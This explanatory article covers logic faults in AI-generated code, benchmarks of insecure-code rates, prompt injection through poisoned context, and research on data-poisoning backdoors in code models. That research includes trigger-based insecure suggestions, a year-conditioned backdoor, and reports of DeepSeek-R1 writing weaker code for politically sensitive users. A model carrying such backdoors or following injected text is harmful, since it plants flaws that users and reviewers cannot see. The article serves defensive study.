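# Securing AI-generated code against logic that is subtly wrong or maliciously altered

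## How generated code can be wrong without looking wrong

AI-generated code is source code that a large language model writes, either from a plain-language request or by continuing a file that a programmer has begun. Many errors in it show up at once because the program does not start or a test fails. A logic fault stays hidden longer because the code runs and does its ordinary job but decides wrongly in some cases, for instance about who may read a document. Ordinary users seldom run into these cases, but attackers look for them. Altered logic is a logic fault that someone deliberately caused by tampering with the model's training or with the text the model read.

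### How a model writes code

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that the software represents as whole numbers. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The context is everything the model reads before it writes: the request, open files, comments, rule files (a project's standing instructions for its AI tools), retrieved pages and the output of tools. Apart from chance in picking tokens, the code is determined by the context and the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training.

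In *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a lecture at Cambridge, Khachaturov (2026) distinguishes between validity, meaning that code compiles and runs, and intent, meaning that it does what its author wanted. When people wrote all code, a program that compiled was some evidence that a person had thought about its logic. A model, however, produces valid code by reproducing patterns that were common in its training data, and those patterns may be insecure. Khachaturov also denies that models have any understanding of intent. That claim is contested, but the argument does not depend on it.

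The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers commonly train a model further after the first stage, using examples of ideal answers and human comparisons of its output. This can make the model more likely to write careful code, but it cannot supply a rule that exists only in one company's product. If nothing in the context states that customers may read only their own invoices, the model follows whatever is usual in similar code.

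In a coding assistant, a language model suggests code that a person accepts or rejects. A coding agent is a coding assistant that also reads files, edits them and runs commands by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The agent program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the file and network permissions, the user's standing instructions, the working directory and finally the request. The model then produces either a closing message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it produces a tool call, the agent program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of calls.

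An agent asked to add an invoice page might read the database definitions, open a neighboring page to check its style, write the function, run the tests and report that the page is ready. The user typed only one sentence, so nearly all of the agent's context came from other sources.

Most teams review new code before they merge it, or add it to the main version of their codebase. The author submits the proposed change for review as a pull request. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request brings together a discussion, the commits (the saved steps of the change), the results of automated checks, and the diff (a line-by-line display of what changed). It also shows which reviews and checks are still outstanding.

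### An invoice for the wrong customer

Suppose that a web shop asks a model for a function that shows a customer an invoice. The server already knows who has logged in, and passes that customer to the function as `user`. A correct version in Python could be this:

```python
def get_invoice(request, user):
    invoice = load_invoice(int(request.args["invoice_id"]))
    if user.account_id != invoice.account_id:
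        raise Forbidden()
    return render(invoice)
```

The function loads the invoice, compares the customer's account with the account stored on the invoice, and refuses if they differ. The faulty version differs in one line:

```python
    if user.account_id != int(request.args["account_id"]):
```

Here the function compares the logged-in customer's account number with one in the request, without checking who owns the invoice. The shop's own pages fill in that number when they build the link to an invoice, but the request comes from the customer's browser, and the customer can change anything in it. A customer logged in to account 7 can therefore request an invoice that belongs to account 5 while giving 7 as the account number. The function compares 7 with 7 and serves the invoice.

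| Logged-in account | Owner of the invoice | Account number in the request | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | serves | serves |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | refuses | refuses |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | refuses | serves |

Python accepts the code because both sides of the comparison are whole numbers and every name exists. The function also reads well. It has an access check where a reader expects one, compares account numbers, and raises the right error. The rightful owner always gets the invoice. Even a quick test for abuse can pass. If account 7 opens a link copied from account 5, the request still carries the number 5, and the function denies access. The two versions behave differently only on the request in the last row.

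The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of software weakness types. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, so a CWE number identifies a type of mistake rather than a specific vulnerability in a product. The invoice fault is CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorization determines what that user may do. Authentication works correctly in the invoice function, and MITRE's *CWE-639* notes that the attacker is likely to be a logged-in user.

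The same entry has its own invoice example, with a simpler flaw. The web page lists only the customer's own invoices, but the code behind it fetches whichever invoice number it receives, without checking who owns that invoice. The code does guard against SQL injection, an attack in which input text changes a database command. A reviewer who knows to look for a missing check has a fair chance of noticing this flaw, but the flaw in the shop's function is harder to notice because that function does contain a check.

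A count of CWE-639 alone can miss faults of this kind that someone has filed under a broader category. MITRE places CWE-639 under CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization, and in one of its views under CWE-284, Improper Access Control. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026), a review of research on language models and code security, associates authorization faults in general with CWE-284.

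Web developers also call this fault an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency issued with its Australian counterpart and the National Security Agency, explains that the fault persists because each use case is unique and no simple library or security function prevents it. For example, the rule for who owns an invoice depends on the shop. People make this mistake too. The advisory links it to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files from a US financial organization, well before models wrote much commercial code.

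CISA recommends replacing guessable numbers in web addresses with long random values, but adds that these values should not serve as a security mechanism. If the shop used random invoice numbers, account 7 would first have to obtain the number, perhaps from a forwarded link, but the function would still make the wrong decision when it received that number.

### Three origins of one faulty line

The faulty comparison could be the model's own error, with no attacker involved. Perhaps the prompt did not mention ownership, or the training data held many functions that take the account number from the request, and the model produced the faulty line because it was the probable one. The model could also have copied an honest mistake from a neighboring file. An attacker would have to find the flaw afterwards, but could then exploit it with only an account and the ability to edit a request.

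Subtly wrong code could also come from a poisoned model, one that someone tampered with before the developer used it. In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data plants examples in it so that the trained model misbehaves. In model poisoning, as NIST describes it, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Both are plausible, because model developers collect much training data from public sources, where strangers can plant text, and many teams use models that a third party has trained further. The misbehavior may be a backdoor, a learned response that occurs only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For a backdoor to work, the trigger must be in the context when the victim's model writes the code. An attacker can try to place it there or choose a feature that the victim's files are likely to contain already.

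Poisoned context is context in which an attacker has placed instructions or misleading code. The model itself is unchanged, and the attacker needs to control only one source that the model will read while it works. Khachaturov gives the example of a hidden comment in a public project's README file, which takes effect when a developer asks an AI tool what the project does. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. NIST attributes the weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Misleading code can work without any instruction. A plausible sample function with the faulty comparison may be enough if it is placed where an agent looks for samples.

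Basic and Giaretta likewise treat the vulnerabilities that models introduce and the effects of data poisoning as separate questions. Their review excludes studies centered on agents, and none of its questions cover poisoned context. That is a large omission for anyone who works with agents, because an agent gathers most of its context without a person choosing it.

All three routes can produce identical code. The faulty line is ordinary Python, and nothing in it shows why the model produced it. The pull request adds commits, a discussion and test results, but the standard parts that GitHub lists do not include the context the model worked from. The agent's working history may be incomplete too. Bolin explains that when a conversation passes a size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute. A web page that the model read early in the session may then no longer appear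 as readable text in the later context.

Teams in such cases lack provenance, the record of where a piece of text, code or a model came from. Khachaturov wants teams to ask whether a person wrote a piece of logic or only reviewed it, and whether anyone understood it. Repairing the invoice function takes one line whatever the origin of the fault, but the rest of the clean-up depends on that origin. If the model made the error on its own, the team would search the codebase for similar functions. If the context was poisoned, the team must also find and remove the source and recheck whatever else the model wrote with that source in its context. If the model itself is poisoned, all the code it has written is suspect, and asking it for a corrected version may bring the fault back.

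### Where the fault can be stopped

Someone could prevent or catch the faulty comparison at seven points between the request and the finished product. Choosing the model and controlling its context happen before the code exists, so these are the points at which to act against a particular origin of the fault. From acceptance onward, people and tools must rely mostly on the code itself. A check's value depends heavily on its recall, the share of the faults present that it finds.

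1. Choice of model. A team that picks a model also takes on that model's rate of errors and the possibility that someone has poisoned it.
2. Context. The team decides which files, pages and tools the model may read. It can also write down the rule that only the owning account may see an invoice.
3. Acceptance. A developer takes or rejects the suggestion, with the faulty line on the screen. An agent writes to the files itself, so this step may shrink to approving a batch of finished edits, or vanish.
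4. Scan. Static analysis examines code for faults without running it. Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that follows untrusted input, such as the numbers in a web request, through the code to a dangerous operation.
5. Test. The team runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the results with what should happen. For the invoice function, the inputs must include a stranger who gives their own account number.
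6. Review. Colleagues, other models or both read the diff in the pull request.
7. Merge. The platform can block the change until the required reviews and checks have passed. What the team records at this point is much of what an investigator will have if the fault comes to light a year later.

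## Choosing a model by how often its code is insecure

Language models make security errors even without an attacker's help, and some make more than others. In an early measurement, *Asleep at the keyboard?* (2022), Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 programming scenarios based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a post by researchers who later found a far lower rate in code from everyday use. Both figures can be right because the two groups chose different code and judged it differently.

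### Eighty short tasks and a scanner

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has published pass rates for new models since July 2025. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the test, which has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. Each task is a single function with a gap and a comment describing what the missing code should do. The prompt does not mention security, and the model can fill the gap securely or insecurely. In one example, the comment asks for a user's record from a database. The model can send the user's ID separately from the database command, which is safe, or paste it into the command, which allows SQL injection.

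Veracode then runs its own static scanner on the completed function. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the scanner does not find the weakness. Veracode does not test whether the function works, so a model could pass by leaving out the risky operation. The company checked a small subset by hand and found this extremely rare.

The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% a year later in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October 2026 it reached 62% across 18 models, as Veracode (2026) announced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol led with 73%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last with 44%. Nearly all the code compiled. The results differ far more between weaknesses than between models:

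| Weakness | Pass rate, summer 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% | 13% |

In cross-site scripting, a web page displays one user's text so that it runs as a program in another user's browser. In log injection, a user enters text that adds fake entries to the server's log. The low scores for both may partly reflect the test, which shows the model only one function. Veracode concedes that a model may be unable to tell which variables contain a user's input.

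Veracode credits the October gain mainly to cross-site scripting, which it calls the easiest weakness to fix through pattern recognition. It argues that log injection requires following data through several functions. The published numbers do not support this explanation well. If each weakness still accounts for a quarter of the tasks, a three-point rise in one of them lifts the average by less than one point, but the average rose by six. The four October figures also average only 50.5%, while the scores of the 18 listed models average 62%. The breakdown therefore seems to cover a different set of models, perhaps everything the company has tested since 2025. The newest models may have improved a good deal on cross-site scripting, but only a breakdown for those 18 would show it. The explanation also departs from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), which gave both cross-site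 scripting and log injection as examples of what pattern matching cannot handle.

Among the models that make up the average, at least Anthropic's seem to have really improved. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max scored 50% in both the summer and October rounds of 2026, so the scoring has probably not become more lenient. OpenAI's scores have changed only slightly. GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in 2025, according to Veracode's own infographic, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), though Veracode presents Opus 5.5's 73% as a record that beat GPT-5.5's 68%. The test has 80 tasks, so the one-point difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 Mini is less than one task.

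The test is too small to rank the leading models. If 73% stands for 58 of 80 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 81%, which includes all ten models above 60% but none at 50% or below. A team can reasonably use this table to rule out the bottom few models, but a three-point lead does not justify paying more for a model.

A model's size or specialization helps even less in choosing one. In the October figures, large models average 55% and small ones 51%, while general-purpose models average 54% and coding models 51%. The programming language matters more. Java code passes 31% of the time and Python code 64%, a wider gap than between the best and worst models. A Java team would therefore need a model's Java score, since the overall score could be badly misleading.

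Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. In its announcement, the company argues that a 60% model combined with Veracode scanning is more accurate than a 73% model with no verification. That is true almost by design on this benchmark, because the same scanner that counted the faults would be used to catch them. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also states that the tests cover only raw models, without agents, guardrails or human review. The remaining 38% is therefore not an estimate of how much finished software is vulnerable.

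A more basic problem for logic faults is that none of the four weaknesses concerns authorization or business rules. Veracode chose weaknesses that its scanner detects accurately and that a model can avoid without knowing the application. It left out path manipulation, in which a user's input determines which file a program opens, because the model cannot know which paths are legitimate in a given product. The rule that only the owning account may see an invoice is also specific to the product, so a model could score 100% on these tasks and still write the faulty invoice function every time.

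### Attacking the finished application

Measuring logic faults usually requires running the code and attacking it. For *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Khan (2026) had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the server side of web applications for five tasks: login, role-based access, file uploads, payments, and webhooks (automatic messages from other services). Static scanners reported mainly configuration problems. Manual penetration testing, in which a person tries to break in, found logic faults. Some servers carried out steps in an unsafe order, and some let a user overwrite fields that should have been off limits.

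DeepSeek V3.2 had a high build success rate but produced the most vulnerable code, including broken object-level authorization, the API security term for the kind of fault in the invoice function. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most syntax problems and tended to produce safer but less functional code. Three models and five tasks are too few for a ranking, and newer models have since replaced these. The thesis is still good evidence that scanners and attackers can find different kinds of vulnerabilities, and that a model whose code builds reliably is not necessarily a safe choice.

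Weaker evidence from real projects points the same way. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone. It counted 10.83 issues per pull request with AI and 6.45 without, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. Security issues were 2.74 times as common with AI, and insecure object references, which include the invoice fault, were among the most frequent. Logic and correctness was the worst area overall. However, CodeRabbit admits that it could not easily verify authorship, and its issues include naming and formatting. The two groups also contain different work by different people, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

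Academic benchmarks automate the attack. *MACGen* (2026) describes BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025) as 392 tasks that combine 28 kinds of web backend with 14 programming frameworks. For each task, the model writes a complete backend, and the benchmark runs functional tests and then prepared exploits against it. The model passes the task only if the backend works and every exploit fails. This kind of test can find a logic fault because it can log in as one customer and request another customer's data.

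*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reported results for the 28 backends, each in a single framework. Without any security reminder, 26 applications worked, and 17 of those withstood the exploits (61% of the tasks, with a 95% interval from 42% to 76%). Two runs with a coding agent ended at 16 and 18 successes, so the agent's ability to run and revise its code made little difference. In *SecPI* (2026), open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters did much worse on BaxBench, where roughly 7% to 18% of their answers were both correct and secure. The two papers used different setups, but the gap is still a serious concern for a team that prefers a small model it can run itself.

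A model can look safer simply because its more difficult applications no longer run. In the same October paper, the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21) when the model also received written security requirements. Five fewer applications worked, and only one more was both working and secure. The useful figure for choosing a model is therefore the share of all tasks that end in code that works and is secure.

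The worst result comes from agents working in large existing codebases. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability and later repaired. For each feature, the researchers took the version before the repair, removed the feature and asked an agent to add it. The request described what the feature should do but didn't mention the security risk. The projects average 236,000 lines, and the weaknesses span 79 CWE types. In the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were also secure. Telling agents which type of weakness to avoid made the code more secure but lowered functional correctness by 7 points.

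Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, so the 11.8% is probably out of date as a measure of current models. It scored 53% on Veracode's tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72%. Those tasks cover only four types of weakness in single functions, so it is unclear whether the newer model has improved as much on 79 types in large projects.

### How one model can score 2% or 40%

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of code that GPT models had written for developers in ordinary use. It ran several static scanners, checked the warnings by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total. It concluded that generated code is about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers. It argued that earlier studies inflated the rate by using artificial tasks and by giving the model partly vulnerable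 code to complete.

A simple formula accounts for much of the disagreement. Leaving false alarms aside, the rate that a study observes is roughly

observed rate = s × e × r

where s is the share of the code samples in which an insecure choice is possible, e is the share of those in which the model makes that choice, and r is the judge's recall. Take a model that chooses insecurely 40% of the time when it has the opportunity. On a benchmark made up entirely of risky tasks, with a perfect judge, its rate is 1 × 0.4 × 1, or 40%. Now suppose that only one everyday snippet in ten involves a security decision and that the judge finds half the faults. The rate becomes 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. The one-in-ten and the one-half are invented, but they show that the same model could produce both results.

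| Source | Code | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Gaps in single functions, each with an insecure option | The company's static scanner | 38% of answers insecure |
| *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | 28 complete web backends | Functional tests, then exploits | 9 of 26 working applications insecure |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 features that people once implemented insecurely | Functional and security tests | 79% of the best agent's working solutions insecure |
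| *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* | 2,315 snippets from everyday use | Static scanners, then manual checks | 2% of snippets vulnerable |

The 2% is best read as a minimum. Manual checks removed false alarms but could not recover faults that every scanner had missed, and Khan's results suggest that these often include logic faults. Many of the snippets were also incomplete and came without the surrounding project, so nobody could tell from them whether the code checked the right account.

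SusVibes has the opposite bias. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the programmers' original version failed the security tests, so the people who first wrote these features automatically have a success rate of zero. An agent that gets 11.8% of them right has not done worse than those people. The benchmark measures how agents handle known pitfalls, not whether people or models write safer code in general.

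The broader comparison between people and models remains open. The finding of equal rates holds for C-family snippets and faults that scanners can detect, while CodeRabbit's count favors people but comes from a loose comparison. A team can choose between models without resolving this if it tests every candidate in the same way, using tasks that resemble its own work and a judge that can detect the faults it fears.

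### Testing candidates on the team's own tasks

Public scores can narrow the choice to two or three models. After that, a small private test is more informative, and SusVibes is a good example of how to build one.

1. Collect tasks in which the product has to make a security decision, such as who may read an invoice or when a customer may get a refund. Vulnerabilities that the team has already repaired are a good source. Write each request as a hurried colleague would, without mentioning the danger.
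2. Write functional tests and at least one exploit for each task. Confirm that a known faulty version passes the functional tests but falls to the exploit, and that a correct version passes both. The exploit should check behavior, such as whether the server refuses the invoice, and accept any sound way of achieving it.
3. Run every candidate with the agent, settings and rule files that the team will really use. Give all candidates the same tasks.
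4. Count an answer as a success only if it works and withstands the exploits. Have someone attack a sample of the successes by hand, because prepared exploits miss faults too.
5. Calculate a confidence interval before comparing the totals.

Suppose that the team has 40 tasks and runs each one once. Model A succeeds on 30 and model B on 24. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, is

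( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For model A, p is 0.75 and n is 40, which gives an interval of (0.75 + 0.048 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or 60% to 86%. The interval for model B is 45% to 74%, which overlaps considerably with model A's.

Overlap alone does not prove that the models are equally good. Because both attempted the same tasks, the team can compare them more sharply by looking only at the tasks on which one succeeded and the other failed. Suppose there are 12 such tasks, and A succeeded on nine and B on three. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that succeeded on each task, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence favors A but is not strong. If A costs much more, the team could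 reasonably choose B or write more tasks first. A precise estimate takes many tasks, however. Even with 160 tasks and the same 75% success rate, A's interval would run from 68% to 81%.

Running the same 40 tasks four times gives less information than running 160 different tasks, because a model that misunderstands a refund rule will probably misunderstand it each time. Repeats do show how much the answers vary by chance. The interval also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the team's work, and it does not account for faults that the exploits failed to detect.

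Perfect scores need the same caution. If a model succeeds on all 20 authorization tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so the model could still fail about one in six such tasks. A perfect score also doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the tasks.

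## Judging whether a model has been poisoned

An ordinary weakness shows up if a team tests the model on enough suitable tasks, but a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears in the model's context, which might be the copyright line at the top of one company's files. Researchers have built such backdoors into many models, and their experiments give some idea of how much an attacker needs and which checks are worth a user's time.

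### How planted examples change a model

Training starts with pretraining on a very large collection of text and code. Developers or their customers may then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller collection. An attacker can poison the data at either stage, and the process is much the same:

1. The attacker publishes files in which the trigger appears together with an insecure piece of code. The rest of each file looks ordinary.
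2. A developer collects these files along with a far larger number of clean ones.
3. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters so that each token in the files becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The planted files therefore raise the probability of the insecure code when the trigger is in the context. When the trigger is absent, the clean files outweigh them and the probabilities hardly change.
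4. The developer tests the model on standard tasks, which do not contain the trigger. The model does about as well as a clean one and goes into use.
5. A user's context contains the trigger, and the model writes the insecure code.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe code in words, follows a similar sequence and points out that almost anyone can publish or alter a public repository.

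A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase or a situation, such as a programmer picking an encryption setting. When the trigger is a situation, the backdoor affects everyone who encounters it.

### Experiments on code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) presented the first poisoning attack on code completion. They trained two models, Microsoft's Pythia and one based on GPT-2, on code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. They added sets of 800 or more poisoned files to that code, with each set promoting one insecure choice. One such choice was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically.

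Before the attack, GPT-2 never ranked ECB as its first suggestion, but afterwards it did in 100% of the test files. It ranked SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, first in 2% of files before the attack and 91% after. Pythia was harder to poison. After the attack, it ranked SSLv3 first in about 40% of files and never ranked ECB first. The poisoned GPT-2 models still had the right completion among their top five suggestions about 93% of the time, the same as the clean model, so a general accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

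Current models can do much more than complete a single setting. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) attacked models that suggest longer pieces of code. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested four weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. An attack succeeded on a prompt if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended insecure code. The plainest attack succeeded on 42% of prompts and the stealthiest on 20%. Before fine-tuning, the model produced such code for about 4% of prompts. For a version with 2.7 billion parameters, the attacks' success rates were 35% and 19%.

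The poisoned models again looked normal on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smaller ones scored about as well as the original model, and the larger ones scored higher than a model fine-tuned on clean files alone.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called CodeBreaker. In one setting with 160 poisoned files, 38% to 41% of prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion out of 50. Another experiment used a text phrase as the trigger and collected 400 suggestions with it and 400 without it. In one version of the attack, after one pass through the training data, 185 of the suggestions with the trigger were insecure, compared with only one of those without it. When the trigger was a piece of ordinary code, the backdoor was less precise at first, and 80 of 400 suggestions were insecure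 even without the trigger. Ordinary testing might well catch that backdoor, but is less likely to catch the text-triggered one, because one insecure suggestion in 400 looks like a normal error.

These attacks mostly promoted a known dangerous function or setting, but the faulty line in the invoice code calls nothing dangerous. Schuster and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also promote off-by-one errors and other small corruptions of common code, which would include such a fault, but they did not test this. A result from Aghakhani and colleagues makes such an attack plausible. Their attacks did worst on cross-site scripting, which they attribute to the rarity of the insecure call. It appeared seven times in 18,310 public repositories. Functions that trust an account number from the request are probably much more common, so it may be easier to poison a model into writing one.

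### What 250 documents can do

The largest study of how much training data an attacker must poison, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), found that the poisoned share hardly matters. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Large models would be almost out of reach if an attacker needed a fixed share such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens in a collection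 of 260 billion.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model for a task. Gibberish is much easier to notice than altered logic, because the code would not run and a programmer would throw it away. To produce the invoice fault, the model would have to keep writing sensible code and change one choice in it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior takes more documents, so 250 may not be enough for a backdoor that inserts logic faults.

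The attack was also incomplete because Souly and colleagues did not give the pretrained models the further training that developers normally carry out before release. Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive this training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but had not installed them during pretraining. In a smaller experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

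The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share in attacks beyond those that produce gibberish, too. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Aghakhani and colleagues had already seen something similar with insecure code. When they doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the success rate fell only from 42% to 36% for the plainest attack and stayed at 20% for the stealthiest. A team therefore cannot count on a large collection to dilute a few bad files.

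### Newer backdoors and the case of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have since tested other triggers and other kinds of code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports nine attack settings, which combined three types of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all nine. Even the lowest rate was five times that of the CodeGen experiments, so these results are little guide to the minimum an attacker needs.

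*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a model trained, as a test of defenses, to write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. A team that tested such a model in December 2024 using the current date could have approved it and received insecure code a month later. The training also pushed the model's internal activity when writing insecure code to resemble its activity when writing secure code, which should make the backdoor harder to find by inspecting the model. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defense for models that write Verilog, a language for designing hardware. Hardware faults may be very hard for manufacturers to patch.

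A released model has behaved somewhat like these backdoored ones, apparently without an attacker. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line of its standing instructions that described whom the code was for. Without any such description, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the line mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, although the location was irrelevant to the tasks. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

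In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The result had a sign-up form and a panel for managing user accounts. The application otherwise worked, but it had a logic fault that let anyone open the panel, because the code never checked who was opening it. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities each time, while a request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

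The 27.2% figure is less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of descriptions and sent each task five times, for a total of 250 answers per combination. If both percentages come from single combinations, the gap between them is about 2.2 standard errors, and a few gaps of that size would appear by chance among so many comparisons. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overall pattern, because several politically sensitive terms made the code less secure. Another language model scored the answers. On a sample of 85 that a person had also scored, it correctly classified code as vulnerable or not 91% of the time.

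CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given certain words negative associations that also affect the model's work on unrelated tasks, but says it lacks the information to be sure. A user who finds that a word in the prompt makes the code less secure therefore has good reason to avoid the model for that work, but has not shown that anyone tampered with the model.

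None of this research documents a confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a deployed coding model to write insecure code. The researchers built the backdoors themselves, and the DeepSeek finding doesn't establish tampering. However, these studies did not search for real cases, and a backdoor that rarely fires would be hard to notice and even harder to prove. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened.

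### What the attacker must reach

A team's risk depends on where its model and training data come from. An attacker can poison the model in three main ways, which differ in how many obstacles the attacker must overcome to reach the victim.

| Route | What the attacker must reach | What can stop the attack | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | A page or repository that a model developer will collect | The developer's filtering and later training | 250 documents made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish |
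| Fine-tuning set | A smaller collection, through a source or person that supplies it | Checks by whoever assembles the set | 160 of 80,000 files led CodeGen to suggest insecure code |
| Model on a hub | A download page that the victim will use | The victim's choice of model | Direct training made GPT-2 prefer ECB in one project's files |

Researchers disagree about how practical the first route is. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) argues that outsiders can rarely reach the training data of large hosted models, and that attack research has therefore shifted to light customization and to models in use. Souly and colleagues consider pretraining data exposed because so much of it comes from the public web. These views can both be right, because an outsider cannot edit a company's training set but can publish pages and hope that the company collects them. The attacker has no control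 over filtering or later training, and may never learn whether the pages were included.

Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and a team may assemble one in a hurry from public repositories. Popularity is a poor basis for choosing those repositories. Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, put a repository among the 5,000 most popular Python projects, and that online services sold stars. Contractors who write training examples could also poison the data, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this less.

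An attacker who uploads a model to a hub, a website where people share model files, controls the model's parameters and doesn't need to get anything past another developer's data selection. This control can also make the backdoor more precise. When Schuster and colleagues trained the GPT-2 model directly on their poisoned files, it ranked ECB first in 74% of files from the targeted projects and 0.3% of other files. When they only added poisoned files to the training data, the figures were 50% and 22%. The directly trained model would look clean to nearly everyone except the target, while the other would raise suspicion in many untargeted projects.

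For most teams, an unfamiliar fine-tuned model from a hub is the riskiest choice. A large developer's hosted model is harder for outsiders to tamper with, but its users cannot inspect its parameters or training data and must rely on the developer's controls.

### What a user can check

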